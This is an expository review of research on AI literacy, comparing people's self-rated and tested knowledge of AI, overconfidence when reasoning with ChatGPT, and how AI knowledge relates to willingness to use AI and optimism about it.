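All three studies used a questionnaire called MAILS, in which people rate their own abilities with AI, but they used different tests of knowledge. One was designed for university students. Another, AICOS, has 51 questions on six subjects, including how AI works, its ethics and how to detect it. The median adult got eight questions right on AICOS-S, a 12-question version of AICOS.

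| Test | Self-rating | People | Correlation | Weight in the pooled figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University students' test | MAILS | 120 | .21 | 4% |
| AICOS | MAILS | 514 | .04 | 19% |
| AICOS-S | Short MAILS | 2,131 | .05 | 77% |

The pooling works like this:

1. Convert each correlation *r* to *z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)). The size of the sampling error in *z* depends almost entirely on the number of people, which makes the studies easier to combine. Small correlations hardly change, and .21 becomes .213.
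2. Give each study a weight of its number of people minus three, so 117, 511 and 2,128.
3. Take the weighted average: (117 × .213 + 511 × .040 + 2,128 × .050) ÷ 2,756 = .055.
4. Convert the result back to a correlation, which leaves it at .055.

Verí's method weights studies more equally when there are real differences between them. It estimated that there were none, so sample size alone set the weights. Another standard method estimated some differences and gave .072.

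The usual formula for a 95% interval would give .018 to .092, which excludes zero. Verí uses a wider interval because three studies are too few to show how much results vary between studies. So there may be a weak link between self-ratings and knowledge, or none.

The largest study has an unresolved inconsistency. It reports a correlation of .05 with a *p*-value of .11, but with 2,131 people the *p*-value should be about .02. The two numbers would be consistent if the researchers calculated the correlation from only about 1,000 people, and the pooled figure would then be .06. If they used the whole sample and the *p*-value is correct, the correlation would be about .035 and the pooled figure would be .04. Neither possibility changes the conclusion.

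More importantly, all three studies come from one research group and cover German-speaking adults. If people answer MAILS in some peculiar way, all three results would be affected. Verí also identified other studies that might qualify but had not finished extracting their figures. Researchers in Taiwan and the United States also found weak links using different questionnaires and tests, which is the best reason to believe the result.

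### Random error can't hide a strong link

A correlation can be low because the measures are poor. Someone who guesses well on a 12-question test scores higher than her knowledge warrants, and such random errors make any real link look weaker. Researchers use a number called reliability to describe how consistently a measure ranks people, and it is 1 if there is no random error.

Verí doesn't correct for measurement error. The standard correction divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. AICOS-S has a reliability of .71. If we assume .90 for the self-rating, which is fairly typical of a good questionnaire, the pooled correlation becomes .055 ÷ √(.71 × .90), or about .07, and the top of the interval rises from .156 to about .20. For the true correlation to be .5, both measures would need reliabilities of around .11, meaning their scores would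 be mostly random error.

AICOS scores also correlated .58 with scores on another knowledge test, and AICOS-S scores correlated .59. The correlations could not be this high if the tests were too noisy to detect a link with self-ratings.

Self-ratings of AI knowledge probably reflect whom people compare themselves with as well as what they know. An accountant whose friends are programmers may give herself 2 out of 5, while an equally well-informed colleague who explains chatbots to his parents every Sunday gives himself 4. Both would give much the same answer next month, so the questionnaire would look reliable despite this systematic error.

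### Teachers who were tested on what they rated

Another possible explanation for the German results is that MAILS and the tests cover different things, so a person could be right about her ability to use AI and still fail questions on how it works. Zhang and colleagues reduced this problem in their survey of 288 Taiwanese teachers by building the self-rating and the test on the same framework. The links between self-ratings and test scores were somewhat stronger but still weak.

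| Self-rating | Test of conceptual understanding | Test of evaluating what AI can do | Test of practical and ethical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts | .24 | .14 | .14 |
| Use | .18 | .10 | .10 |
| Evaluation | .17 | .10 | .07 |
| Ethics | .23 | .17 | .11 |

All four of the teachers' self-ratings correlated most strongly with conceptual understanding, even when another part of the test matched the rating more closely. Self-ratings on ethics, for example, correlated more strongly with scores on concepts (.23) than with scores on practical and ethical use (.11). Teachers seem to have had a slightly accurate general sense of how good they were with AI, but little idea of what in particular they knew.

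The highest of these correlations is .24. Correcting for random error raises it to a little over .3, the most favourable figure in the study. The 12 correlations average about .15. When Verí added that average to the three German results, the pooled figure rose only to .079.

Zhang and colleagues also sorted the teachers into groups with latent profile analysis, the method that the study of Chinese nurses used.

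| Self-rating | Test score | Teachers |
|---|---|---|
| High | Lower | 43 |
| Low | Near average | 59 |
| Average | Fairly high | 47 |
| Fairly high | Fairly high | 40 |
| Near average | Near average | 99, in two groups |

The researchers classed 43 teachers as overestimators, 59 as underestimators and 47 as balanced. But the balanced group also rated themselves lower than their scores would suggest, so 106 teachers in all underestimated themselves, compared with 43 who overestimated themselves.

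That doesn't show that teachers in general are modest, because both measures are distances from the group average, so the gaps between them must add up to zero across all 288 teachers. The groups could look the same even if every teacher in Taiwan overrated their own knowledge. They do show that some teachers overrate themselves relative to their peers and others underrate themselves. A school that offered training only to teachers who asked for it would miss some who needed it and enrol some who already knew the material.

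It isn't clear whether training makes self-ratings more accurate. Zhang and colleagues report that overestimation appeared only among the 186 teachers who had already studied AI literacy, 75 of whom overestimated mildly. They later contradict this by writing that overestimation was milder in this group than among teachers who hadn't studied it. The two groups may differ only in how the researchers labelled them. Of the 102 teachers who hadn't studied AI literacy, 33 had average self-ratings and slightly low scores. That is much the same pattern as the mild overestimation in the trained group, but the researchers called it a modest gap.

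### Students with more experience and lower scores

Experience with AI can raise confidence without raising knowledge. Das, Thompson and Bego (2026), in *Incoming Engineering Students’ GenAI Literacy*, surveyed new engineering students at the University of Louisville in their first week of classes in autumn 2025. The 212 students in the analysis answered 11 multiple-choice questions about generative AI (software that produces content such as text and images) and rated their own abilities. The correlation between their test scores and their self-ratings was .07, which is close to zero.

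Students with more experience of AI rated themselves higher than other students did (.68 versus .60 on a scale from 0 to 1), but they answered fewer questions correctly (55% versus 60%).

The difference in scores is about half a question. It is just statistically significant by the usual standard, but the knowledge test was weak, with a reliability of .53. Das and colleagues had started with nine more questions and dropped them because the answers were barely related to one another. They also excluded 14 students for suspicious patterns of answers to true-or-false questions, all of which were among the nine dropped. Choices like these could matter when the difference is this small.

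One question may have counted against experienced students because its answer key was out of date. It asked whether generative AI is unlikely to give an accurate summary of the latest financial market trends in real time. The key marks this as true because the tool's data may be old. But by autumn 2025, popular chatbots could search the web, and a student who had seen one do so had good reason to disagree. This could explain some of the gap, but it could explain all of it only if the two groups answered that question very differently.

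Das and colleagues conclude that frequent use may build confidence without understanding, but few of their students were frequent users. Of the 101 in the more experienced group, 59 said only that they had used AI intentionally more than a few times, and nine chose either of the two heaviest categories of use. A safer conclusion is that having tried AI made these students feel more capable but gave them no visible advantage on the test.

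Some of the students' self-ratings were slightly more informative than others. Ratings of their ability to recognise AI correlated .20 with test scores, while ratings of their ability to use it correlated −.05. In Taiwan, too, teachers' ratings of their grasp of concepts, which included telling AI devices from other devices, correlated slightly better with test scores than did ratings of their skill in using AI. People who are comfortable using a tool may therefore assume they understand it.

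### Which measure predicts good work with AI?

A low correlation doesn't show which measure is wrong. A defender of self-ratings could say that multiple-choice questions test trivia, and that people's own judgment is a better guide than any quiz to whether they can get useful work out of a chatbot.

The Louisville questions came from a longer test called GLAT, and its designers checked it against this objection. Verí reports that Jin and colleagues (2025) had 83 people take the 20-question test, rate their own ChatGPT skills, and do tasks with AI's help. The test scores predicted how well people did the tasks. The self-ratings did not, and their estimated link to performance was slightly negative.

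A sample of 83 people is too small to rule out a modest link. The analysis also adjusted for the GLAT score, so it tested only whether the self-rating predicted anything beyond what the test did. Even so, this is better evidence than a correlation between two questionnaires, because the outcome was work that people did.

Some self-ratings do predict performance. Lau and colleagues (2026) developed a 13-item questionnaire about critical thinking when using AI, covering habits such as verifying what a chatbot writes. In a fact-checking task with a chatbot, people with higher scores judged more accurately whether claims were true. People can probably report their habits more accurately than their knowledge, because they may not know which facts about AI they have never learned.

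### What the public gets wrong

The Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 American adults in August 2025 and published the data. *How do people think AI works?* (2026), an independent analysis of the data, reports that 86% knew that chatbots write text and answer questions, but far fewer knew how chatbots do this.

| What a chatbot does when you ask it something | Share who chose it |
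|---|---|
| Looks up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| Guesses the next words from patterns it learned (correct) | 28% |
| Follows a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| Passes the question to a person who writes the answer | 6% |

Random guessing among four options would give 25% correct. 39% correctly said that AI learns to write by reading huge amounts of text. 51% knew that "hallucination" means the AI makes things up, and 21% thought it meant the AI creates images in its mind.

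People seem to learn little about how chatbots work from using them. Among regular users, 27% chose the correct answer about what a chatbot does, and 44% chose the database answer. Non-users were slightly more likely than users to know what a hallucination is (52% against 49%), but the gap is small enough to be due to chance. However, frequent users did better on how AI learns.

Users understandably fail to work out how a chatbot produces its answers, because one that looked them up would also reply in seconds and in fluent English. Many chatbots now search the web as well, so the database answer is more reasonable than it sounds, although the chatbot still composes its reply word by word. A lawyer who thinks a chatbot retrieves its answers from a database may still be right about how well it drafts a contract. Questions about how AI works don't test knowledge of what it can do, which people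 also need to forecast its effect on their jobs.

Quizzes about what AI can do go out of date quickly. *U.S. Adults Fail AI 101* reports the results of an early one from the Allen Institute for AI, an American research organisation. Only 16% of 1,547 adults passed, which required at least 12 correct answers out of 20. Answers counted as wrong if they said that AI could write basic software by itself, as 79% of people believed, or that it could transcribe conversations as well as an adult human, as 64% believed. AI can now write basic software easily and transcribe that well in many settings, which means many of those answers would now be correct.

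The 16% was a poor measure of ignorance even then. Someone who answered 20 true-or-false questions by tossing a coin would get 12 or more right about 25% of the time. The public did worse partly because people could answer "don't know", which earned no points, so someone who admitted not knowing would score lower than someone who guessed. A researcher who had helped develop software for reading chest X-rays was unsure how to answer the question on that subject.

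### The Dunning–Kruger pattern and how it can arise by itself

Das and colleagues suggest that the Dunning–Kruger effect may explain why their students' confidence didn't match their knowledge. In 1999 the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning reported that people who did worst on tests of logic, grammar and humour greatly overestimated how they compared with others, while the best performers slightly underestimated themselves. Their explanation was that recognising good work takes the same skills as doing it. Christopher Koch notes in *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) that researchers still dispute how to measure and interpret the effect.

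One reason for the dispute is that the pattern can appear even when unskilled people are no worse than others at judging their own skill. Suppose 100 people take a test and guess their percentile (the percentage of people they beat), and their guesses average 50 and are unrelated to their scores.

- The bottom quarter really stand at the 12.5th percentile on average. They guess 50, so they overestimate by 37.5 points.
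- The top quarter really stand at the 87.5th percentile on average. They also guess 50, so they underestimate by 37.5 points.

A graph of these results would seem to show that incompetent people are conceited and competent people are modest, even though everyone guessed equally badly. If people also tend to think they are above average, and all guess that they are at the 65th percentile, the bottom quarter overestimate by an average of 52.5 points and the top quarter underestimate by 22.5. This closely resembles the 1999 result.

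An unreliable test makes the Dunning–Kruger pattern stronger, because some people land in the bottom quarter through bad luck with the questions, and their higher opinion of themselves may be partly right. The Louisville test had low reliability and almost no correlation with self-ratings, so it would produce a Dunning–Kruger graph whether or not the weakest students were unusually bad at judging themselves.

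To find a real effect, researchers have to show that low scorers misjudge themselves more than this arithmetic alone would produce. The results from the teachers and engineering students can't settle that, because nobody asked either group to predict its scores.

### Guessing your score after using a chatbot

In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (2024), later published in the journal *Computers in Human Behavior*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues asked people to estimate their scores on a test of logic, not of knowledge about AI. In the first of two studies, 246 Americans answered 20 logic questions from the Law School Admission Test with ChatGPT, which they had to consult at least once per question. They then estimated how many they had got right.

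On average they got 13.0 right and thought they had got 16.5. The researchers round this overestimate to four points.

| Group by score | People | Average score | Average estimate | Overestimate | Percentile they guessed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 110 | 10.8 | 15.3 | 4.5 | 65 |
| Second | 59 | 14 | 17.4 | 3.4 | 71 |
| Third | 55 | 15 | 17.4 | 2.4 | 72 |
| Highest | 22 | 16 | 17.7 | 1.7 | 71 |

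The last column is close to the hypothetical case above. The lowest-scoring group thought they had beaten 65% of the others and the highest-scoring group thought they had beaten 71%, so people had very little idea how they ranked.

Fernandes and colleagues conclude that the Dunning–Kruger effect disappeared when people used AI. The lowest-scoring group overestimated its results by 4.5 points and the highest-scoring group by 1.7. Dolan (2025), in *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence*, mistakenly took the conclusion to mean that low and high scorers inflated their results by similar amounts.

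The researchers base their conclusion on a statistical model that separates two causes of overestimation. The first is general optimism, which raises everyone's estimate. The second, σ (sigma), describes how closely estimates follow skill. When σ is 1, estimates rise in step with skill. When it is above 1, they rise more slowly, which together with optimism produces the Dunning–Kruger pattern. σ was 1.01 in the ChatGPT group, compared with 1.78 in an earlier sample of 3,543 people who took the same test without AI.

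On this account, people who scored low using ChatGPT were as optimistic as everyone else and no worse at judging themselves. They still overestimated by more points, partly because they had more room to do so. Someone who gets 16 out of 20 right can overestimate by four points at most.

Another possibility is that ChatGPT left little difference in skill to detect. About 59% of participants described relying on it heavily, often by pasting in the question and accepting the answer. If most people submit the same chatbot's answers, their scores will be similar, and the remaining differences will depend less on how well each person reasons.

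People also overrated the chatbot. They thought ChatGPT would get nearly 18 right on its own, but it averaged 13.7. Anyone who copied its answers and believed it was nearly perfect would expect to score about 17, so people may have misjudged the tool more than themselves. The study used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and the same estimate might be correct with a much stronger model.

### Does AI cause the overestimation?

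The second study compared 245 people who used ChatGPT with 207 who worked without AI, and the researchers promised a bonus for accurate estimates. The ChatGPT group scored 13.3 and estimated 17.1, which is 3.8 points too high. The group without AI scored 9.7 and estimated 13.6, an overestimate of 3.9 points.

AI therefore raised people's scores and their estimates by about the same amount, so the gap between them did not change. This comparison suggests that people overestimate themselves on these problems with or without AI. HIIT, a Finnish research institute, goes further than the comparison supports in the title of its account of the work, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, and so does Koch, who writes that the gap widens with AI.

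The groups may not have been fully comparable. The researchers started with 250 people in each and removed 43 from the group without AI but only 5 from the ChatGPT group, mostly for finishing too quickly. The bonus was only 50 pence, so the study can't show whether people would judge themselves more accurately if more were at stake.

People's confidence in individual answers was not much more accurate. In the first study, their confidence averaged 82 out of 100 when they were right and 77 when they were wrong. Between a right and a wrong answer from the same person, the person was more confident in the right one about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

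### "AI literacy" and overconfidence

The most widely repeated finding from this research is that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence", as Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, told HIIT.

The study measured AI literacy with SNAIL, a questionnaire of 31 statements on which people rate their own technical understanding, critical appraisal and practical use of AI. It did not test their knowledge, so HIIT's article is correct elsewhere when it refers to users who considered themselves more AI literate.

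People who rated their technical understanding higher also gave higher estimates of their scores (a correlation of .17), but they didn't score higher (−.06). As a result they overestimated more (.21). The other two parts of SNAIL had no significant link with overestimation.

People who rated their technical understanding highly also rated their test results highly. This looks like shared-method bias, and it doesn't show that learning about AI makes people overconfident. In the second study, only the ChatGPT group completed SNAIL, so we can't tell whether the link differs among people who worked alone.

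## Optimism compared with rated and with tested knowledge

People who say they understand AI tend to view it favourably. But those who do well on tests of AI knowledge are often less willing to use it, even though they think it more capable and fear it less. Few of these studies covered jobs, so most measure attitudes related to optimism about work, not that optimism itself.

### People who feel informed

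In August 2023, researchers surveyed 1,506 American adults, using quotas to match the population on sex, age, ethnicity and education. They asked how capable AI was of doing various tasks in healthcare, education and the creative arts. Respondents also rated their own knowledge of AI and took a short test in which they said whether each of five technologies used AI.

| Where people judged AI's ability | Link with self-rated knowledge | Link with tested knowledge |
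|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | .26 | .07 |
| Education | .17 | .10 |
| Creative arts | .17 | .11 |

These coefficients are standardised, so the .26 means that people whose self-rated knowledge was one standard deviation higher rated AI's ability in healthcare about a quarter of a standard deviation higher. The comparison is between people who were alike in age, sex, education, past chatbot use and the other things the survey measured.

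Self-rated knowledge was more strongly linked to optimism than tested knowledge was in all three areas, but the difference was modest outside healthcare. The test was also a rough measure, with only five questions, so random error probably weakened its links to optimism more than it weakened those of the self-ratings.

The same survey asked whether AI would act in the best interest of patients, students and others. Test scores had no significant link with the answers. People who rated their knowledge highly were more likely to say yes for healthcare and the creative arts, but less likely to say yes for education. People can think highly of AI's ability and still be pessimistic about work, because someone who believes that AI plans lessons well has more reason to worry about teachers' jobs.

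In most other research, too, people who feel informed about AI are more favourable to it. *Beyond the machine* (2026) describes a study by Robles and Mallinson in which citizens who felt more informed about AI were more supportive of its use. Among the radiologists surveyed in 2019, those who called their knowledge intermediate or advanced were less afraid of being replaced.

Some studies that seem to be about understanding AI measured something else, such as whether people use it. Horowitz and Kahn (2021), in *What influences attitudes about artificial intelligence adoption*, surveyed 690 American local officials in October 2020 and report that "self-reported familiarity with AI" is associated with approval of its uses. Their familiarity index, from 0 to 3, counted whether officials used AI at home, at work or both, and whether they used services such as Netflix and Pandora that recommend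 films or music, so an official could get the top score without knowing how AI works.

Each extra point on the index was associated with 0.235 points more support for self-driving vehicles and 0.165 points more for autonomous surgery, on a five-point scale. Officials at the top of the index were therefore more favourable than those at the bottom, by about 0.7 points for the vehicles and 0.5 points for the surgery. The first coefficient may be an error, because the article gives the same number, as 23.5%, for the effect of frequently using ridesharing apps.

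*Difference in and Influences on Public Opinion About Artificial Intelligence* (Rice and Wu, 2025) analyses a telephone survey of 32,330 adults in 20 economies, which Pew carried out between December 2019 and March 2020. Although the paper's subtitle includes the word "knowledge", it had no question about how well people understood AI. The nearest question asked how often people saw, heard or read news about science. People who followed science news were slightly more likely to call AI good for society, as were people who trusted institutions such as the government and the news media. Following science news and trusting institutions, together with age, sex, education, religion and the economy where people lived, explained 14% to 19% of the variation in opinion.

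Rice and Wu left out the 14% of respondents who said "both", "neither" or "don't know", or who refused to answer. Of the rest, 65% said that AI had mostly been good for society. Because of this exclusion, the results can't show whether people who followed science news were more ambivalent.

The kind of understanding that people rate also matters. In *Why (not) use AI?* (2025), people who rated their understanding of AI ethics highly found uses of AI slightly less acceptable. People who worry about AI may well read more about it and so think they understand its ethics. For personal uses of AI, people who rated their AI skills highly were no more accepting than others, but they were more confident in their judgments. This fits the idea in attitude psychology that knowledge makes opinions firmer without making them more favourable, though the knowledge here was self-rated.

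### Seven studies with a surprising result

Most people expect those who know more about AI to want to use it more. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, asked four groups about this, and between 64% and 74% of each group predicted it. They also asked 36 executives at a European insurance company which customers they would target with new AI products, and all 36 chose those who knew more about AI.

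Their seven studies mostly found the opposite. Six of them measured "AI literacy" by testing people's knowledge of AI. The researchers wrote one 25-question test after reviewing teaching materials and academic work. For the other test, they chose 17 questions from sets that Claude and ChatGPT had written to match a published list of skills.

| Study | Who took part | What counted as receptivity | Correlation with AI knowledge |
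|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 countries | Agreeing with four statements about AI products and companies | −.60 |
| 2 | 234 undergraduates | Using a chatbot for written assignments | −.23 |
| 3 | 401 online workers | Having used five kinds of AI tool | −.28 |
| 4 | 1,006 Americans | Preferring AI to a human for five tasks | −.32 |
| 5 | 1,000 online participants | Agreeing with the four statements from Study 1 | −.07 |
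| 6 | 1,099 online workers | Preferring AI to a human for 26 tasks | −.19 |
| 7 | Half of 1,006 consumers | Preferring AI for ten tasks that call for human traits | −.24 |
| 7 | The other half | Preferring AI for ten tasks that don't | +.16 |

Tully and colleagues report how far receptivity fell with each correct answer. These figures are hard to compare across studies because the tests and rating scales differed, so the table gives correlations, calculated from their *t*-statistics with the formula *r* = *t* ÷ √(*t*² + degrees of freedom). This gives −10.80 ÷ √(116.6 + 1,004), or −.32, for Study 4 and −2.25 ÷ √(5.1 + 998), or −.07, for Study 5. The two figures for Study 7 are approximate and assume that its two groups were the same size.

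Of 100 people who scored in the top half on the test, you would expect about 40 to be in the top half for receptivity in Study 4 and about 48 in Study 5.

The samples and tests differed between these two studies, but the difference in questions probably mattered more. In Study 4, people chose between AI and a human for creating a recipe, designing a business plan, suggesting what to do on a date, training new employees and inventing a funny story. In Study 5, they rated their agreement with general statements, such as that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks, which is much closer to measuring optimism. The negative link with knowledge nearly vanished when people were asked whether AI is good on balance rather than whether they would give it a particular task.

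Study 1 found the largest correlation but is the weakest evidence about individuals, because it compared countries. It related an index of each country's "AI talent", built from job titles, programming activity and coursework, to attitudes from an Ipsos poll of 19,504 adults in late 2021. Nobody tested what the people in the poll knew about AI. People in countries with many AI engineers could be warier of AI products on average than people in countries with few, even if the better-informed people within each country were the keener ones.

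Countries with many AI engineers also tend to be richer. When Tully and colleagues controlled for the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, education and income, the link shrank by 40% but remained significant. In Study 5, they gave the same four statements to individuals and found a correlation of −.07, compared with −.60 between countries, so the comparison between countries is a poor guide to how people within a country differ.

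In Study 2, some of the link may come from academic ability. A student who writes well has less need for a chatbot to write a report on the origins of the First World War, and she may also do better on tests. Study 3 accounted for this with 20 questions on history, biology, geography and literature. People who did well on these questions also used AI less, but the link with AI knowledge remained after the researchers adjusted for their scores.

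### Does AI seem magical to people who know less?

Tully and colleagues explain their results by saying that AI seems more magical to people who don't know how it works. For example, someone who knows little about AI may think that a program that predicts whether an audience will laugh at a joke must have a sense of humour. This seems magical to him, and his awe makes him want to use the program. Someone who knows more about AI realises that the program can find patterns in thousands of old jokes without having a sense of humour, so she may admire the result but feels less awe.

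In Study 4, people with lower test scores agreed more with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry". The correlation between knowledge and seeing AI as magical was −.34. Receptivity fell by 0.10 points with each extra correct answer, and seeing AI as magical accounted for between 0.01 and 0.03 points of that fall. Most of the link between knowledge and receptivity must therefore have other causes.

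The explanation has more support in Study 5, which also measured awe. The path through magic and awe accounted for between 0.02 and 0.05 points per question, compared with 0.04 for the whole link. But both studies measured everything at once, so the order of events could be different, and people who already love their chatbots may be more inclined to call them magical.

Study 7 is a better test because the researchers varied the tasks. They used Claude to make ten pairs of tasks. In each pair, one task called for distinctly human traits and the other didn't. In journalism, for example, the two tasks were writing an opinionated editorial and checking facts and sources. Each participant saw only one kind of task. People who knew more about AI were less receptive to it for tasks that called for human traits, as in the earlier studies, but more receptive to it for the other tasks.

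The magic explanation predicts this reversal, since there is nothing magical about a computer checking facts. The reversal also fits a simpler explanation, that people who know more about AI have a better idea of what it is good for. They may want AI to check facts because facts have right answers, and prefer a human columnist because they see little value in an opinion that no person holds. Study 7 did not measure magic or awe, so it can't distinguish between the two explanations.

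### Which tools people had tried

Study 3 is the only one of the seven that asked people what they had done rather than what they would prefer or agree with. *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?* (Inouzhe Valdes, 2026) reanalysed Study 3's public data and reproduced the overall link, but found that it depended heavily on the type of tool.

The survey asked about image generators, productivity tools, website design services, health apps and writing assistants such as ChatGPT. About two-thirds of people had used a writing assistant in the previous six months. For each of the other four kinds of tool, between 65% and 78% had not used one in that time.

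People who scored one standard deviation higher on the test (a little over two more questions right) had 32% lower odds of having used one of those four less common tools. For writing assistants, the odds were 6% lower, which is compatible with no link. According to his model, someone who got about eight of the 17 questions right had a 50% chance of never having used one of the less common tools, compared with 82% for someone with a perfect score. For writing assistants, the chance rose only from 27% to 35%.

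The lack of a link between people's scores and their use of writing assistants is uncertain. When Inouzhe Valdes allowed for the same factors as Tully and colleagues, including readiness to adopt technology, people with higher scores used writing assistants significantly less often. He also split the tools into groups after seeing the original results, which gave him more freedom to find a pattern. His main conclusion still seems right. Study 3 shows that people who know less about AI report having tried more kinds of AI product, but it is weaker evidence that they are keener on AI in general.

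Careless answers could also produce part of this pattern. Someone who clicks at random does badly on the test and has an 80% chance of reporting that they have used any given tool, because four of the five answers meant having used it. Random clicking would greatly inflate reported use of meditation apps, which few people have used, but would add little to reported use of ChatGPT, which most had already tried.

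Carelessness could even produce the reversal in Study 7. Random clicking gives ratings near the middle of the scale. If attentive people mostly want a human to write editorials and AI to check facts, careless people will seem keener than attentive people on AI for editorials and less keen on it for fact-checking.

The researchers checked for careless answers, although some of the checks were easy. In Study 5, participants only had to subtract 4 from 12, and 20 of the 1,020 failed. In Study 2, 42% failed a harder check, but excluding them did not change whether the result was significant. Careless people should also have done badly on the general knowledge questions in Study 3, and controlling for those scores did not remove the link. Carelessness is therefore unlikely to fully explain the correlations, but it may have made some of them larger.

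### Less willing and less afraid

In Study 5, people who knew more about AI rated it as more capable of tasks such as driving a car and writing a news article (a correlation of .15), and they were less afraid of what it would do to humanity (−.11). In a follow-up to Study 6, people who knew more about AI considered it more ethical to use AI for the 26 tasks.

People who understand AI better are less willing to use it, but that doesn't mean they are pessimistic about it. A funeral director who understands AI well might refuse to let it write a eulogy and still expect it to help the economy and do no harm to her trade. Someone who knows less might happily let it write the eulogy, yet worry that it will make people obsolete.

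Tully and colleagues came closest to asking about work with the statement "I fear that artificial intelligence will make humans become obsolete", one of four in their measure of fear. They combined it with statements about losing our humanity, losing touch with each other and AI turning against us, so the result is weak evidence about jobs.

People who fear AI more are usually somewhat less willing to use it. Schwesig, Brich and colleagues found in *Using artificial intelligence (AI)?* that people's perceptions of AI's risks and opportunities predicted their willingness to use it. In Study 5 by Tully and colleagues, high scorers had less fear and a better opinion of AI's ability, both of which should have made them more receptive. Controlling for those two differences strengthened the negative link between knowledge and receptivity, so something else about high scorers was making them less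 receptive.

The Reuters Institute's survey is the closest evidence on how tested knowledge relates to optimism about work. Journalists who scored high on its test of AI knowledge saw more opportunity in AI but no less threat. Tully's results don't contradict this, since a journalist can see an opportunity in AI for the profession and still want to write her own articles.

### Knowledge of what?

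The subject of the test can change the result, as it did in the older research on attitudes to genetically modified food. Klein-Avraham, Ston and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring different types and domains of AI knowledge*, tested 800 Israeli internet users with 26 questions on three types of knowledge:

- what AI is and where people encounter it
- how AI systems work and how people use them
- how AI produces its outputs and what those outputs are like, which the researchers call epistemic knowledge

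The questions also covered the technology, its users and its effects on society. Verí reports that people with more epistemic knowledge tended to trust generative AI less, as did people with more knowledge about society.

This makes sense given what the questions covered. Learning that a chatbot can write a false sentence as fluently as a true one is a good reason to trust it less, but learning that a spam filter uses AI gives no reason to distrust it. A single score for "AI knowledge" can hide the difference between these two kinds of knowledge.

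Trust in AI also differs from optimism about its effect on work, and one can rise as the other falls. A paralegal who has seen chatbots invent court cases may trust them less and so feel safer in her job.

In other research, people who knew more about AI rated its benefits more highly. *Knowledge, Attitude, Benefits, Risks, Barriers, Professional Impact, and Preparedness of Nursing Students* cites a study by Said and colleagues that found this. *Acceptance and Readiness for AI Among United Arab Emirates–Based Health Care Practitioners* cites similar results for doctors who used AI to diagnose diabetes, as support for the deficit model. But it first describes the model as saying that people with more knowledge judge risks and benefits more accurately, and then as saying that they see fewer risks and more benefits. These are the same only if uninformed people are too pessimistic. A nurse who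 thinks that a chatbot looks up its answers in a medical database would see more risk, and judge it more accurately, once she learned how it works.

### Why one link can't stand in for the other

Optimists don't necessarily know more about AI, even if they feel well informed and people who feel well informed know a little more. That would follow only if the correlations were very strong.

Suppose that optimism about work and self-rated understanding correlate at .4. This is an illustrative figure and a generous one. The pooled correlation between self-rated understanding and test scores is .055. The correlation between optimism and test scores must then lie within these limits:

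1. Multiply the two known correlations: .4 × .055 = .022. This is the middle of the range.
2. For each known correlation, work out the share of variation that it leaves unexplained, which is 1 − *r*². That gives 1 − .16 = .84 for optimism and 1 − .003 = .997 for test scores.
3. Multiply the two shares and take the square root: √(.84 × .997) = .915.
4. Subtract this from the middle and add it: .022 − .915 = −.89 and .022 + .915 = .94.

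Both known correlations are therefore consistent with optimists being far better informed than pessimists or far worse. Self-ratings leave so much of the variation in optimism and in test scores unexplained that the unexplained parts could be related in almost any way.

Values near either limit are very unlikely in practice. If optimism and test scores were connected only through self-ratings, their correlation would be .022, and 51 of every 100 people in the upper half on the test would also be in the upper half for optimism. Nobody can know whether self-ratings are the only connection without testing people.

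Even a better self-rating scale wouldn't establish that optimists know more about AI. When optimism correlates with self-ratings at .4, self-ratings would have to correlate with test scores at more than .92 for you to be sure of that. Two good tests of AI knowledge correlate with each other at only about .58.

### Why people who feel informed might like AI

Shared-method bias could explain much of the link between self-rated understanding of AI and favourable views of it. Suppose a habit of choosing high ratings accounts for 30% of the variance both in people's ratings of their own understanding and in their ratings of AI's prospects, and the two are otherwise unrelated. The ratings will then correlate at √.30 × √.30 = .30. If the habit accounted for 10% of the variance in each, the correlation would be .10.

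Nobody knows what share of the answers in these surveys reflects a habit of choosing high ratings for everything, but in some surveys it must have been well under 30%. In Abedin and colleagues' survey of healthcare staff, the correlation between excitement about AI and feeling informed was at most .17. In the 2023 American survey, people who rated their knowledge highly were less likely to think that AI would serve students' interests, whereas the habit would have made them more likely to say so. Shared-method bias probably inflates the link between optimism and rated knowledge without creating all of it.

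People who use AI may come to like it and feel they understand it without learning how it works. The officials Horowitz and Kahn surveyed fit this explanation, as do developers who use AI daily. In the 2023 survey, self-rated knowledge was still linked to a higher opinion of AI's ability after the researchers controlled for past use of chatbots and image generators. But they had asked only whether people had ever used one, so someone who had tried ChatGPT once counted the same as someone who used it all day. The self-ratings could therefore still reflect a good part of the effect of use.

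General confidence with technology is another possible explanation. In Tully's Study 3, people who were readier to adopt new technology did better on the test (a correlation of .27) and used more AI (.17), yet people who did better on the test used less AI. If confident people rate their own knowledge highly, a self-rating scale that mixes confidence with knowledge would mainly measure confidence.

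People can also be confident that they know AI's risks and still miss some of them. In *Rethinking AI literacy education in higher education*, students specialising in AI-related fields reported greater awareness of AI's risks than other students did and were more willing to adopt AI, but they recognised fewer of the risks in realistic scenarios.

### Women, men and exposure to AI at work

Women tend to be more wary of AI than men. Female officials in Horowitz and Kahn's survey were significantly less supportive of self-driving vehicles and autonomous surgery. *Women perceive AI as riskier than men do, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a survey of 3,049 Americans and Canadians, led by Sophie Borwein, that looked into the reasons.

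One reason was that women were more averse to risk in general. The researchers asked people whether they would prefer $1,000 for certain or a 50% chance of $2,000. The two are worth the same on average, so choosing the certain sum shows a dislike of risk. The other reason was that women were more exposed to harm from AI at work. The researchers estimated this exposure from people's education and occupation.

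Borwein's team also described to respondents a company adopting generative AI, and varied the chance that its workforce would benefit on balance. As that chance fell, women's support for the company's decision dropped faster than men's. This result, one of the few in this research that directly concern work, suggests that some of women's wariness is a response to uncertainty. If women simply disliked AI, the gap between their support and men's should have stayed about the same whatever the odds.

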